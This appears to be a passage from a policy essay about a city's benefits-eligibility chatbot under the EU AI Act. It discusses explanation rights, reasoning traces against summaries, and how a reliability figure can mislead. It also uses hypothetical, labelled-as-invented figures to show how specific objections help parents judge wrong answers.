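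The EU's explanation rights would probably give the parent little help, because the city has not made a decision about them and won't make one if they believe the chatbot and never apply. Since August 2026 the chatbot's provider has had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, according to the European Commission. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, but it is unclear whether a chatbot that only gives advice counts. If it does, and the city is already using it when the high-risk rules take effect, the city has until August 2030 to comply.

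A full trace might contain the line "some schemes ignore children's savings, but I will count them here". A parent who read that far could look up the rule. A summary might give only the conclusion that household savings of €12,000 exceed the limit, and labelling it as a summary wouldn't reveal that the children's savings might not count. If the city keeps full records, an advice charity could search them for conversations about a child's account and find all the families who received the same wrong answer.

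The value of a reliability figure depends on how the city calculates it. Suppose testers ask the chatbot 1,000 questions about savings and it gets 900 right. It tells 800 people that they qualify and is right about 760 (95%). It tells the other 200 that they don't qualify and is right about only 140 (70%). "Right on 90% of savings questions" would be true but misleading for this parent. A more useful figure would be that three in ten people who are told they don't qualify actually do. With those odds, applying is worth an average of €720 in the first year.

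Showing the strongest objection to the answer could be even more useful: "This answer counts €3,000 in your child's account. If the scheme ignores children's savings, you qualify." The parent can then see what to ask the benefits office without knowing the law. They couldn't learn that from a general warning that the answer may be wrong. The table uses invented acceptance rates to show what a user test might find for the 200 people the chatbot tells they don't qualify.

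| Display | Accept the answer when it is right (140 people) | Accept the answer when it is wrong (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 119 (85%) | 48 (80%) |
| General warning | 84 (60%) | 32 (53%) |
| Specific objection | 105 (75%) | 27 (45%) |

With the general warning, 16 more people apply for money they are owed, but 35 more apply for money they are not owed. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d', stays at about 0.2. The warning may still be worthwhile, because a pointless application wastes an hour or so, while failing to make a valid one costs €2,400 a year. The specific objection leads to 21 more valid applications and only 14 more pointless ones, and raises d' to about 0.8. Only a test could show whether real users respond like this.

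Now suppose the city uses the same software to decide applications, and the parent applies. The refusal letter explains that the family has €12,000 in savings, including €3,000 in the child's account, and would have qualified with €2,000 less. The CJEU suggested that this kind of explanation might be enough. It accurately describes what the software did, and a parent who takes it to an adviser can contest the refusal. But a parent who treats it as advice might spend €2,000 to get under the limit, even though the family already qualified.
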